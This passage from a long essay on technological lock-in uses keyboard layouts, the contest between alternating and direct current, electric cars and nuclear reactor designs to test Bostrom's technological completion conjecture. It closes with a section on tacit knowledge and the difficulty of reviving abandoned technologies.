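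So the students overcame the disadvantage of an unfamiliar layout within days. But a customer who tried both layouts for ten minutes in a shop would almost certainly prefer the one that resembled QWERTY.

QWERTY has a different weakness on phones, where many people type by sliding a finger from letter to letter while software guesses the word. The finger passes over R on the way from T to E, so the swipes for "steam" and "stream" are nearly identical. In *FUTO Swipe*, Miller and Kostarevas (2026) measured how often their software's first guess was right when it didn't use the rest of the sentence. It was right for 92.9% of words on QWERTY, 96.8% on ClearFlow (a layout designed to give words distinct shapes), and 97.7% on their own layout, KASROZ. QWERTY therefore produced about three times as many errors as KASROZ.

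This difference is much larger than any the better typewriter studies found, but the comparison has limits. The 52,629 QWERTY swipes and only 2,804 KASROZ swipes came from separate collections, and Miller and Kostarevas measured accuracy, not speed. On a real phone, software that uses the whole sentence as context would also correct some of the errors.

### An unused design is not an unbuilt one

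Even if Dvorak were twice as fast as QWERTY, its failure to spread would not contradict the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture does not require people to use the capabilities they obtain, and anyone who wants to type on Dvorak can already do so.

Dvorak was also cheap to build. A manufacturer only had to rearrange the keys of an ordinary typewriter, so the layout could exist with hardly any customers, and Strong could test it against QWERTY. Nobody can run such a test on a design that exists only on paper. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a design can stay dominant for more than a century, but it is little evidence of whether people will build an alternative that is very expensive to try even once.

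Neglect can still leave a design partly undeveloped. The neural networks that turn swipes into words usually learn from swipes on one particular layout. Layouts such as ClearFlow had no public collection of swipes, and so no published network that could recognise them well. Miller and Kostarevas solved this by giving their network the positions of the keys as an input. During training they also rotated, flipped and stretched the keyboard and the swipes together, so that the network could not memorise one arrangement. All of the training swipes came from people using QWERTY in English. In shorter training runs, the network recognised 3% of words on ClearFlow when trained without these distortions and 96% when trained with them. Bostrom expects general progress to make neglected technologies easy to develop, and in this case data from QWERTY users helped develop swipe typing for other layouts.

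## How did direct current and electric cars return after losing?

Between about 1890 and 1920, alternating current displaced direct current in American power networks, and petrol engines displaced batteries in cars. Both winners then dominated for generations. Unlike the Dvorak keyboard, direct current and electric cars are now spreading again, so their histories show how a lock-in can end and how long that can take.

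### Why alternating current won

Direct current flows steadily in one direction, while alternating current reverses direction many times a second. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station began supplying lower Manhattan with direct current in 1882. Knowledge Problem's *Would Thomas Edison Recognize Today's Grid* points out that to sell electric light, he had to bring together generators, wires, capital, customers and technical standards as well as a good lamp. Putting this system together gave him a head start in an industry with strong increasing returns to adoption.

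Thomas Edison backed direct current, while his rival George Westinghouse backed alternating current. According to The Fusion Report's *Why Data Centers Are Switching to High-Voltage DC Power*, direct current's main weakness in their contest was that it was difficult to distribute.

The power sent into a line equals the voltage times the current, but the power lost as heat equals the square of the current times the line's resistance. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage therefore cuts the loss by a factor of 100. Suppose a station sends 100 kilowatts into a line with a resistance of one ohm. At 1,000 volts, the current is 100 amps and the line loses 10,000 watts, or 10% of the power. At 10,000 volts, the current is 10 amps and the loss is 100 watts, or 0.1%.

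Edison's lamps ran on roughly 110 volts. Delivering 100 kilowatts at that voltage would take about 909 amps, compared with 100 amps at 1,000 volts. To keep the loss at 10%, the line's resistance would have to be about 83 times lower than at 1,000 volts, so the company would need wires with 83 times the cross-section or customers 83 times closer. Direct current was therefore suited mainly to dense city districts.

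High voltage is dangerous in a home, so a supplier needs to raise the voltage for transmission and lower it near the customer. A transformer can do either, with two coils of wire around one iron core. Alternating current in the first coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in the second coil. The ratio of turns in the coils sets the ratio of the voltages. A steady direct current produces a steady field, which drives no current in the second coil. Engineers in the 1880s had no comparably cheap way to change the voltage of direct current. Alternating current lacked a good motor until Nikola Tesla patented one in 1888.

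### A converter that helped one side

By then many city centres had direct-current cables, and customers had bought motors that ran on them. Replacing all of this at once would have been expensive. The rotary converter, a spinning machine that turned alternating current into direct current, made this replacement unnecessary. It was a gateway technology, meaning a converter or adapter that lets rival designs work together. A power company could leave its local cables and customers' motors in place and supply them from a large, distant alternating-current station.

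David and Bunn argue in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (1991) that the rotary converter helped alternating current expand and drive direct current out of American power supply between 1890 and 1910. They first made this argument in 1988, in English.

The converter kept direct current in use in the short run, but it also helped alternating current win. It removed the reason to build another direct-current power station, since a new alternating-current station could serve the old customers too. The old networks could then shrink slowly, and Consolidated Edison did not disconnect its last direct-current customers in Manhattan until 2007. Alternating current would probably have won the long-distance lines anyway because of the transformer. The converter mattered more in the cities, where it lowered the cost of switching.

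### Direct current's way back

Direct current survived where people needed batteries. Telephone exchanges took alternating current from the grid, converted it to direct current and kept lead-acid batteries for backup, according to *The Power Supplement*. Some older data centres still have this kind of equipment. Electronics gave direct current a much larger market, because computer chips run on it.

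Direct current also returned to long-distance transmission, the job for which it had once been least suitable. In 1954 Swedish engineers opened a high-voltage direct-current link to the island of Gotland through an undersea cable. Alternating current works poorly in such cables because much of it goes into charging and discharging the cable itself. Direct current avoids this, but it needs an expensive converter station at each end, so it is economical only on long routes or under the sea.

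Power electronics made the wider return possible. These semiconductor switches can turn a current on and off thousands of times a second, which allows them to change its voltage or convert it between alternating and direct current. Newer materials have made the switches suitable for more uses. Data Center Frontier's *Powering the AI Era* reports that silicon carbide can handle conversion above 1,000 volts, while gallium nitride suits compact equipment at 100 to 650 volts. Many direct-current converters chop the current into pulses, pass the pulses through a small transformer and smooth them out again, so they rely on the same device that had helped alternating current win.

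Solar panels generate direct current, batteries store it, and data centres and electric cars consume it. The consultancy BCG notes that the distribution network between them still runs on alternating current, as it has since the 1890s.

This mismatch has become a serious problem in AI data centres. *Data Centers Are Transitioning From AC to DC*, a Human Progress article quoting the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes how power usually reaches a server. A transformer lowers the voltage of the incoming alternating current, backup equipment converts it to direct current for its batteries and back again, and the server converts it to direct current once more. Each conversion wastes some power. That loss was tolerable when a rack of computers used about 10 kilowatts, but AI racks are approaching a megawatt.

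The arithmetic of voltage and current that once worked against Edison's direct current now favours it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *SolarEdge develops 800 VDC power for AI data centres* (2026) calculates that one megawatt requires 2,500 amps at 400 volts but 1,250 at 800 volts. Halving the current cuts the loss in a given conductor to a quarter. SolarEdge makes power electronics for solar panels and is adapting that experience to data centres.

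NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, plans to convert 13,800-volt alternating current from the grid directly to 800-volt direct current at the edge of the data centre. It says this needs 45% less copper than distributing alternating current at 415 volts. Because the voltage is also higher, direct current accounts for only part of that saving. Its more distinctive advantage is that it requires fewer power conversions.

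Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA are developing a common 800-volt direct-current standard for data centres, but Amazon's cloud business is absent from the effort (Patrizio, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and Nvidia back 800V DC standard for AI data centers*). Some sites already use this voltage, including a 40-megawatt data centre that Foxconn runs in Taiwan (NAND Research, *Data Center Power*). In November 2026, Udinmwen (2026, *China may have just solved AI's biggest bottleneck*) reported that the Chinese company Envision had put an 800-volt system into commercial operation. Envision called it a world first, but Foxconn's site makes that doubtful.

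Most AI data centres are still wired for alternating current. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* (2026) describes a power rack that converts a building's alternating current to 800-volt direct current for nearby computers, without changing the building's electrical system. Like the rotary converter, the rack is a gateway between the two systems, but this one helps direct current spread.

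Direct current has returned within the alternating-current network without replacing it. Alternating current is still used nearly everywhere it was before, including in public grids and household sockets. ABB's *Redefining power infrastructure for AI* describes it as still ideal for older data centres built around ordinary processors, even though ABB sells equipment for the new direct-current system.

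### How the electric car lost

American factories made 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars in 1900, according to census figures quoted in Foreman-Peck's *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*. An electric car cost $1,822 on average, almost twice as much as a petrol car. Petrol vehicles made up 95.1% of American output by 1909 and 99.8% by 1919, according to the Census Bureau's *Automobiles* (1922). Between 1900 and 1909, output of electric vehicles rose to 3,826, but petrol output grew nearly 130-fold.

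Foreman-Peck reports that electric cars in the late 1890s needed recharging every 16 miles, and that their heavy batteries wore out within about two years. Petrol cars improved quickly. The average speed of finishers in French road races rose from 11.8 miles per hour in June 1895 to 26.5 in July 1899.

IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, attributes petrol's dominance from the 1910s to the appeal of touring, Ford's cheap mass production and improvements such as the self-starter, an electric motor that replaced cranking the engine by hand. By 1913, according to an electric vehicle trade magazine, petrol cars contained more electrical devices than any electric car ever had.

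Foreman-Peck denies that chance or lock-in decided the outcome, because petrol cars won in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. If steam had had an even chance in each country, and the four markets had developed independently, it would have lost in all four only one time in sixteen. But the markets were not independent, since he himself describes American firms copying European cars and Henry Ford studying a part from a crashed French one. The timing is better evidence, because American makers had largely given up steam by 1904, four years before Ford's Model T. Mass production of petrol cars therefore cannot explain steam's defeat. This argument is weaker for electric cars, which held out longer.

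The economic historians Taalbi and Nielsen blame the electricity supply for the electric car's early defeat. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they describe their 2021 study of more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942. They found that electric cars cost more, but not relative to their performance. By the 1910s these cars could travel about 90 miles on a charge, but they were hard to recharge outside the cities. Most American households still had poor electricity or none in the early 1930s, and by then the car industry had long since committed to petrol.

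Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated a history in which the grid spread at a similar pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. This shifted the market towards electric cars, especially in big cities. According to Bakker's (2021) summary of the study, *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, electric cars might have taken 68–79% of the market if the grid had spread 20 years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen consider a mixed system most plausible, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside.

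Such a simulation cannot show how petrol carmakers would have responded to stronger competition. But Foreman-Peck's own figures give some support to the idea that electricity supply mattered. Between 1895 and 1904, 13% of new German carmakers chose electric power, compared with 6% in Britain, and he attributes this partly to Germany's better and cheaper supply. Petrol may therefore have won in four countries only because none of them had a good enough grid in time.

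### The long gap

Electric vehicles survived on short, regular routes. American output of electric vehicles fell by 31.8% between 1914 and 1919, but the Census Bureau recorded a 272.8% rise in electric delivery wagons. In Britain, a national grid made electricity cheaper in the 1930s, and electric milk floats became common. A milk float returns to the same depot every day, so it doesn't need a long range or a public charging network.

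These niches kept the design in use but did not produce a battery good enough for a family car. That battery came largely from other industries. *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021) recounts that in the 1990s General Motors and Toyota both wanted a rechargeable battery that the firm Ovonic had developed for consumer electronics. Adapting it to power a car was difficult. Lithium-ion batteries, which power most electric cars today, also found their first large market in portable electronics.

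A better battery did not guarantee sales. Peugeot and Citroën failed to establish their electric models in the 1990s, and Audi failed with a hybrid in 1997. *The emergence of hybrid electric cars* (2010) credits the breakthrough for hybrids after 2000 to sustained efforts by Toyota and California's Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator. Electric cars also needed charging points. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022), which used data from 422 Norwegian municipalities for 2010–2017, supports building chargers early to encourage people to buy electric cars. This finding parallels Taalbi and Nielsen's explanation for the earlier period.

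Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up a quarter of new cars sold worldwide in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Sales of cars with only a combustion engine peaked in 2017. In a later update, *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026), the agency expects electric cars to reach 29% of sales worldwide and more than 60% in China in 2026. In the United States, they made up just under 10% of sales in 2025, far below their 38% share of American car output in 1900.

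Policy still affects electric car sales. European sales rose by more than 30% in 2025 after the European Union tightened its carbon dioxide standards, while American sales dropped late in the year as tax credits ended. But 70% of the battery electric cars sold in China in 2025 were cheaper than the average conventional car, so they no longer need subsidies to compete on price there.

Sales also change much faster than the mix of cars on the road, because people keep the petrol cars they already have. Only about 5% of the world's cars are electric, according to IEA figures.

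### What the two returns have in common

Direct current stayed in use in telephone exchanges, and electric vehicles stayed in use as milk floats, while other industries solved the worst problems of both technologies. Semiconductor engineers made it practical to change the voltage of direct current, and makers of portable electronics paid for better batteries. The priorities of buyers and governments also changed. Repeated power conversions became hard to justify for server racks that use a megawatt, and concern about exhaust fumes, climate change and imported oil weakened the case for petrol. This fits Unruh's view in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that society's dependence on fossil-fuel technology is persistent but not permanent.

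Both returns broadly fit Bostrom's expectation about general progress, but the electric car needed more than his "tiny effort". It also took decades of regulation, subsidies and spending by carmakers. Both designs had changed by the time they returned. An 800-volt data centre uses direct current, as Pearl Street did, but otherwise has little in common with it.

Electric cars took about a century to become a major part of the market again. Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that an earlier electricity grid could have cut carbon dioxide emissions per mile of personal travel by up to 75% in 1940. But people could always buy a battery-powered vehicle or generate direct current, so neither case involved a missing capability.

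Both designs were also useful on a small scale. A dairy could run an electric milk float even if no one else drove an electric vehicle, and a telephone exchange could use direct current even if the rest of the city used alternating current. A design that works only in a very large and expensive plant cannot survive in small uses like these while a rival dominates.

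## Why did light-water reactors win, and what happened to the alternatives?

Nuclear power is a harder test of the conjecture than keyboards or cars because a commercial reactor costs billions of dollars and needs a licence, a trained crew and a factory that makes its fuel. Cowan concluded that light-water reactors dominate largely because the US Navy developed them for submarines, even though many specialists considered other designs better.

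He explains convincingly how light-water reactors won, but his evidence that they were the worse design is much weaker. Every major rival design has either stayed in use or been revived.

### Moderators and coolants

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Uranium-235, the kind that best sustains this chain reaction, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily than fast ones do, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons as they bounce off its atoms. A coolant carries the heat away, usually to make steam for a turbine.

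| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Usual fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water | The same water | Uranium enriched to 3–5% uranium-235 |
| Heavy-water | Water with a heavier form of hydrogen | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite, a form of carbon | Carbon dioxide or helium | Natural or enriched uranium |
| Molten-salt | Usually graphite | Liquid salt with the fuel dissolved in it | Enriched uranium, sometimes with thorium |
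| Fast | None | Usually liquid sodium | Plutonium or more highly enriched uranium |

Ordinary water is cheap, and engineers know it well, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor needs enriched uranium. It also stays liquid at 300°C only under very high pressure. Heavy water absorbs far fewer neutrons, so the reactor can run on natural uranium, but separating heavy water from ordinary water is expensive. Gas allows higher temperatures, but it carries less heat than the same volume of water, which makes the reactor bulky.

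Molten salt and sodium both work at close to atmospheric pressure, but hot salt corrodes metal, and sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. Fast reactors are attractive because they can turn uranium-238, which makes up nearly all natural uranium, into plutonium fuel.

### From submarines to power stations

At the United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955, specialists judged that about 100 types of reactor were not obviously impractical. By 1958 engineers were seriously considering about 12. Cost estimates were little help in choosing among them. In a 1954 comparison that Cowan cites, the boiling-water reactor, a light-water type, had the lowest estimate, at 6.4 mills (0.64 cents) per kilowatt-hour. The estimates were 6.5 mills for a fast reactor, 6.8 for the pressurised-water reactor, the other main light-water type, and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled reactor with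 a graphite moderator. Theodore Stern, who summarised the studies, warned that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might lie within the margin of uncertainty.

By then the Navy had already chosen light water for its nuclear submarines, which, unlike diesel ones, don't need air for their engines. Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, wanted a compact reactor soon and made the choice before studies of some alternatives were complete. He also had a sodium-cooled reactor built for a second submarine, the USS Seawolf. It was expected to perform better than a pressurised-water reactor but was less reliable, as John Lindberg recounts in Nuclear Engineering International, and the Navy dropped it.

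The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In Cowan's account, this put pressure on the American government to show quick results in civilian nuclear power too, which favoured whichever design was closest to ready. Rickover had been working on a light-water reactor for an aircraft carrier. When that project was in danger, he offered to build a civilian power station instead, which would at least teach the Navy something useful. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear policy, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric, the Navy's reactor makers, had completed or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

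Britain and France started with gas-graphite reactors, which run on natural uranium and can make plutonium for weapons. Lindberg notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. But American subsidies for reactors in Europe covered only types already tested in the United States, which helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries.

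The same two companies then subsidised light water at home by offering turnkey contracts, under which the manufacturer fixes the price before construction starts and pays for anything unforeseen. In 1963 General Electric announced the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey and promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the Atomic Energy Commission's figure of a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. European governments took these orders as a sign that light water worked, and when Europeans began to give up their own gas-graphite reactors, that reassured American utilities.

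Very little of this confidence came from experience. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed to produce 926. Cowan takes these figures from *Light Water*, a 1978 book by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, who had worked for the American and French atomic energy agencies. According to Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, a major theme of the book is that the industry settled on one technology too early and then scaled it up too fast.

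Experience from building plants gave light water a further advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than "lock-in" suggests. The economist Martin Zimmerman, whom Cowan cites, estimated that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by another 4%. On those figures, a rival with the same starting costs would have been about 18% more expensive than light water after two light-water plants, and could have caught up by building two of its own. But someone would have had to buy those two plants while Westinghouse and General Electric were selling light-water plants below cost.

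### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan's main evidence is the load factor, a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce running constantly at full power. Up to 1987, light-water reactors averaged about 63% and heavy-water reactors about 73%, so a heavy-water plant produced about 16% more electricity than a light-water plant of the same size. Heavy-water reactors had higher load factors partly because most of them can refuel without shutting down.

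The average combines countries with very different results, and Cowan says in a footnote that it does not control for factors such as regulation. If each country counts once, light water looks much better, mainly because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, although heavy water still leads. The gap has also not lasted, because American light-water plants have averaged about 90% since the early 2000s. Much of their poor early performance therefore came from inexperience and management. A theory of learning predicts this improvement for any design that stays in use, so the 1987 figures are a poor guide to what either design could eventually do.

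Cowan also reports that electricity from Pickering, a Canadian heavy-water station, cost an estimated 75% as much as electricity from Zion 2, a light-water reactor in Illinois. This compares only one pair of plants, and the estimate depends on the assumed load factor. Cowan's sources for heavy-water costs also include Ontario Hydro, which ran Pickering.

The safety argument concerns the heat that radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing after a reactor shuts down, at first about 6 or 7% of full power. A large plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power therefore still has to get rid of roughly 200 megawatts. If a pipe breaks in a light-water reactor, the pressurised water can flash into steam and escape, and the fuel may melt unless emergency cooling starts quickly. In a gas-graphite reactor, tons of graphite absorb the heat, so the temperature rises slowly and operators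 have more time to respond.

The alternatives were not necessarily safer as a group. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 used a graphite moderator and water coolant, and its chain reaction sped up when the water boiled away.

Cowan concedes that he cannot prove light water was inferior. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive. Applying this definition requires knowing how heavy-water or gas-cooled reactors would have developed with the decades of money and customers that light water had.

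### How the rivals performed

Light-water reactors may have won because they were good enough and the other designs had faults that kept buyers away. The record of gas-cooled reactors gives this explanation some support. Canary Media's *X-energy gets federal environmental approval for Texas nuclear reactors* reports that the 330-megawatt helium-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain, Colorado, came online in 1979 and closed after 10 years of malfunctions and expensive repairs.

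Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had worse problems at first. Work on the earliest, Dungeness B, began in the mid-1960s, but it did not supply power until 1983. Yet Cowan notes that from the mid-1980s these reactors looked more reliable than other types. By then, Britain had decided to build a light-water reactor next.

Sodium-cooled reactors have a similarly mixed record. Superphénix, a 1,200-megawatt French fast reactor, was shut down for much of the time between 1986 and its closure in the late 1990s. The BN-600, a Russian fast reactor, has supplied power since 1980 despite repeated sodium leaks in its early years. Sodium is clearly a difficult coolant, but one country that persisted with it got a working power station.

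Molten-salt reactors had the shortest trial. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran an experimental reactor from 1965 to 1969 that produced about 8 megawatts of heat and no electricity. It worked well, but afterwards engineers found small cracks in the metal that had been in contact with the salt. The experiment was too small and brief to show whether a commercial plant would last for decades.

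Buyers had sound reasons to avoid sodium and molten salt, but it is less clear that they were right to give up on the alternatives. Light water got second and third attempts after its early troubles, while the gas-cooled Fort St. Vrain was the only American plant of its size and type. Cowan's gambler similarly abandons a good slot-machine arm after a few bad pulls.

The "good enough" explanation is weakest for heavy water. Canada's reactors were developed without a naval programme and performed well, but they won few customers abroad. Lock-in is a plausible reason, but there are others. The United States already had enrichment plants from its weapons programme, so natural uranium fuel was worth less to American buyers than to Canadian ones. Heavy-water exports became politically awkward after 1974, when India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor.

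### Where the alternatives stand in late 2026

Heavy-water reactors have remained in use. Canada depends on them, and India has continued to build them. Some of the other designs have returned after long gaps, and developers are trying to revive the rest.

| Design | Earlier plant | Newer plant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble-bed, helium-cooled | THTR-300, Germany: 300 MW, closed 1989 | HTR-PM, China: about 200 MW, on the grid since 2021 | 32 years |
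| Helium-cooled, United States | Fort St. Vrain: 330 MW, closed 1989 | Long Mott: 320 MW, has a construction permit, start-up early 2030s at best | Over 40 years |
| Sodium-cooled fast, United States | EBR-II: about 20 MW, closed 1994 | Natrium: 345 MW, under construction, due 2030 or 2031 | About 36 years |
| Molten-salt fuel | Oak Ridge: 8 MW of heat, closed 1969 | TMSR-LF1, China: 2 MW of heat, first chain reaction 2023 | 54 years |

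The most advanced of these is China's HTR-PM, a high-temperature reactor with a pebble-bed core. Its fuel is graphite balls about the size of tennis balls, each containing thousands of coated specks of uranium. Two small reactors drive one turbine. In 2023 the operators ran each reactor at 200 megawatts of heat and then cut off its active cooling. Both reactors cooled down naturally, without an emergency system or any damage. China National Nuclear Corporation has since begun to share the technology. Global Times' *CNNC, IAEA sign HTGR cooperation agreement* (2026) reports that one of its subsidiaries signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency in September covering design, operation, supply chains and training.

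The American equivalent is still a plan. In November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, gave Dow permission to build four Xe-100 reactors, a pebble-bed design from X-energy, at a chemical works in Texas. Each would produce 80 megawatts of electricity, and the plant would also supply the works with steam. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow has not decided whether to build the plant and will consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. A Dow spokeswoman had said earlier that the company did not expect to make a final decision before 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Dow gets EA/FONSI for Seadrift project* (2026).

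TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates, has gone further with sodium. Its Natrium plant in Wyoming combines a fast reactor with tanks of molten salt that store heat, which can raise output from 345 to 500 megawatts for more than five and a half hours. In 2020 the Department of Energy chose Natrium and the Xe-100 for a $3.2 billion programme and hoped to have both running within seven years. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) gives 2030 as Natrium's completion date, three years later than the department had hoped. Construction officially began in April 2026, but the lead contractor, Bechtel, withdrew from the next phase in September, and TerraPower now needs a replacement (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). TerraPower says the schedule has not changed, but Bleizeffer's *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’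 Natrium nuclear power plant project* (2026) gives 2031 as the date the plant will enter service.

Molten salt reactors have the furthest to go. China launched its project in 2011, and its experimental reactor reached full power in June 2024, according to *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (Yam News). Four months later, the operators added thorium, a metal that turns into usable uranium fuel when it absorbs neutrons, and by November 2025 they had measured this conversion inside the reactor. China plans to build a 10-megawatt research reactor next and a 100-megawatt demonstration plant around 2035.

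Corrosion is still the main obstacle. The Chinese team has developed its own nickel alloy to resist it, but only a larger plant can show whether the alloy will last for decades. In October 2026, 57 years after Oak Ridge shut its experiment down, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the reactor developer Thorizon started a programme to collect the corrosion data they need to qualify materials for such a reactor (World Nuclear News, *Thorizon, TNO launch MSR materials programme*, 2026).

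The American company Kairos Power avoids part of this problem by keeping the fuel solid and using the salt only as a coolant. It got a permit in 2023 for Hermes, a test reactor designed to produce 35 megawatts of heat, and another in 2024 for Hermes 2, a larger plant that will also generate electricity. In September 2026 it was still testing shielding and remote maintenance for Hermes 2 in a full mockup of the reactor cavity, according to World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026). Abilene Christian University in Texas has a permit for a one-megawatt research reactor with fuel dissolved in salt.

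Very small reactors are progressing much faster. *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (Patel, 2026) reports that four advanced reactors authorised by the Department of Energy had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026) reports that a fifth followed within weeks. A chain reaction in a test unit proves little about cost or reliability, but it shows that a small company can now start a new reactor, which weakens the idea that only a navy can.

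### Rules, fuel and people

Lindberg argues that nuclear rules developed alongside light-water reactors and became a formidable barrier to other designs, especially in countries that copied the NRC's prescriptive approach. Such rules may require particular equipment rather than the protection it provides. Light-water plants have a strong containment building to hold in radioactive material if the fuel melts. The Xe-100 instead has what the NRC calls functional containment, in which coatings on the fuel particles provide most of that protection. If a regulator still requires the building, the developer has to pay for the same protection twice.

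A smaller emergency planning zone would be a bigger advantage. The zone extends 10 miles around a conventional light-water plant, but X-energy expects the Xe-100 to need only 400 metres. Without that reduction, it would be much harder to put a reactor next to a chemical works.

In 2020 the NRC endorsed a licensing method that starts from the likelihood and consequences of accidents and can apply to any design. Natrium's licence application was the first for a power reactor to be based fully on this method. The NRC approved it in two years, five months less than planned. An executive order now sets an 18-month limit, and POWER Magazine reports that the NRC finished Long Mott's environmental review in under 12 months by using a shorter form of assessment. Long Mott was the third advanced reactor to receive a construction permit in 2026, according to the NRC (2026).

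These permits cover only construction, and both companies will need separate licences to operate. Licensing may also take more work than is visible from the permits, since TerraPower spent years preparing before it applied. Still, Dow has its permit and has not committed to building, so licensing cannot be the only thing holding the design back.

It is also unclear how much the old rules mattered during the long gap, because a country that is building almost no reactors will not build unusual ones under any rules. The U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) calls Natrium's permit the first that the NRC has issued for a commercial non-light-water reactor. (The Atomic Energy Commission licensed Fort St. Vrain before the NRC existed.) But hardly anyone had applied for such a permit. When the NRC accepted TerraPower's application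 in 2024, it was the first of its kind in more than 40 years. Orders for light-water plants had also dried up in the United States by the mid-1970s, about five years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Fuel is a harder problem. Natrium and the Xe-100 need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, which light-water reactors do not use. Suppliers are reluctant to build a factory for this fuel until there are reactors to use it, while buyers hesitate to order a reactor that may have no fuel. In 2022, when Russia was the only commercial supplier, TerraPower announced that the lack of fuel would delay Natrium by at least two years.

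X-energy decided to make its own fuel. In February 2026 its subsidiary TRISO-X received a licence for two plants in Tennessee, which will be the first new fuel factories licensed by the NRC in more than 50 years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC grants license for TRISO-X fuel manufacturing using HALEU* (2026). The U.S. Department of Energy's *TRISO-X Receives NRC Special Nuclear Material License for Advanced Fuel Fabrication Facility* reports that the fuel was still going through irradiation tests.

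Light-water plants can also draw on thousands of experienced operators and on suppliers who make the parts. TerraPower has had to find 12 equipment makers and is building a separate facility to test and handle sodium. When Bechtel announced its departure, it said about 200 staff would move to other nuclear projects, where demand for their skills was growing. An unusual project like Natrium has to compete for such people with other reactor projects in the country.

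### Were any designs lost?

None of the main reactor families has been lost. Heavy-water and sodium-cooled reactors never went out of use, and gas-cooled pebble-bed reactors have returned at commercial scale and molten-salt reactors at experimental scale. Some lesser-known types that engineers studied in the 1950s, such as reactors cooled by organic liquids, are not being revived in a comparable way. But they were another way to produce the same electricity, so their absence does not count against the technological completion conjecture.

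Two properties of the neglected designs come closer to being capabilities in their own right. Fast reactors can get energy from most of the uranium that light-water reactors leave behind, which ordinary light-water plants cannot do. According to Lindberg, other reactor types could use 96% of spent fuel. Russia already runs fast reactors on a commercial scale, and one of them uses plutonium recovered from spent fuel.

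The other is a reactor that cannot melt down. Tests show that the HTR-PM comes close, at least for accidents in which cooling fails. Much of this is due to its small size. A reactor that produces 200 megawatts of heat has to shed only about 13 megawatts just after shutdown, compared with 200 for a large plant. Small light-water reactors can have the same advantage. NuScale, an American company, has designed one that sits in a pool and should cool itself indefinitely without power or operators. The AP1000, a full-sized light-water reactor already in service in China and the United States, can do so for three days. So light-water reactors might have delivered much of the same safety even if no one had returned to pebble beds.

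In April 1986, a few weeks before the Chernobyl explosion, American engineers switched off the coolant pumps of EBR-II, a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, while it was running at full power with its automatic shutdown disabled. The reactor's power fell by itself, and the fuel was unharmed. Nearly four decades passed before China demonstrated natural cooling in a commercial-scale plant.

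## What does it cost to revive a technology whose makers are gone?

Engineers who return to an abandoned design, as reactor developers are doing now, can often find the old drawings and reports but few of the people who built the original. The absence of those people can add years to the work, but in the best-documented cases it did not make revival impossible. It mattered least where engineers only had to reproduce the old technology's function and could change how it was built.

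### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on by practice and have not fully written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Polanyi also saw an industrial case in Hungary, where an imported machine for blowing light bulbs failed for a whole year to produce a flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

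In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had invented it and announced it in 1970. Collins found that nobody succeeded from written sources alone. Every successful builder had been in touch with someone who already had a working laser, usually for a long time. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

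The builders learned some things that their informants did not know they knew. At first nobody realised that one lead in the circuit had to be short. People who copied the layout of a working laser made the lead short without thinking about it, but someone working from a circuit diagram could easily make it too long.

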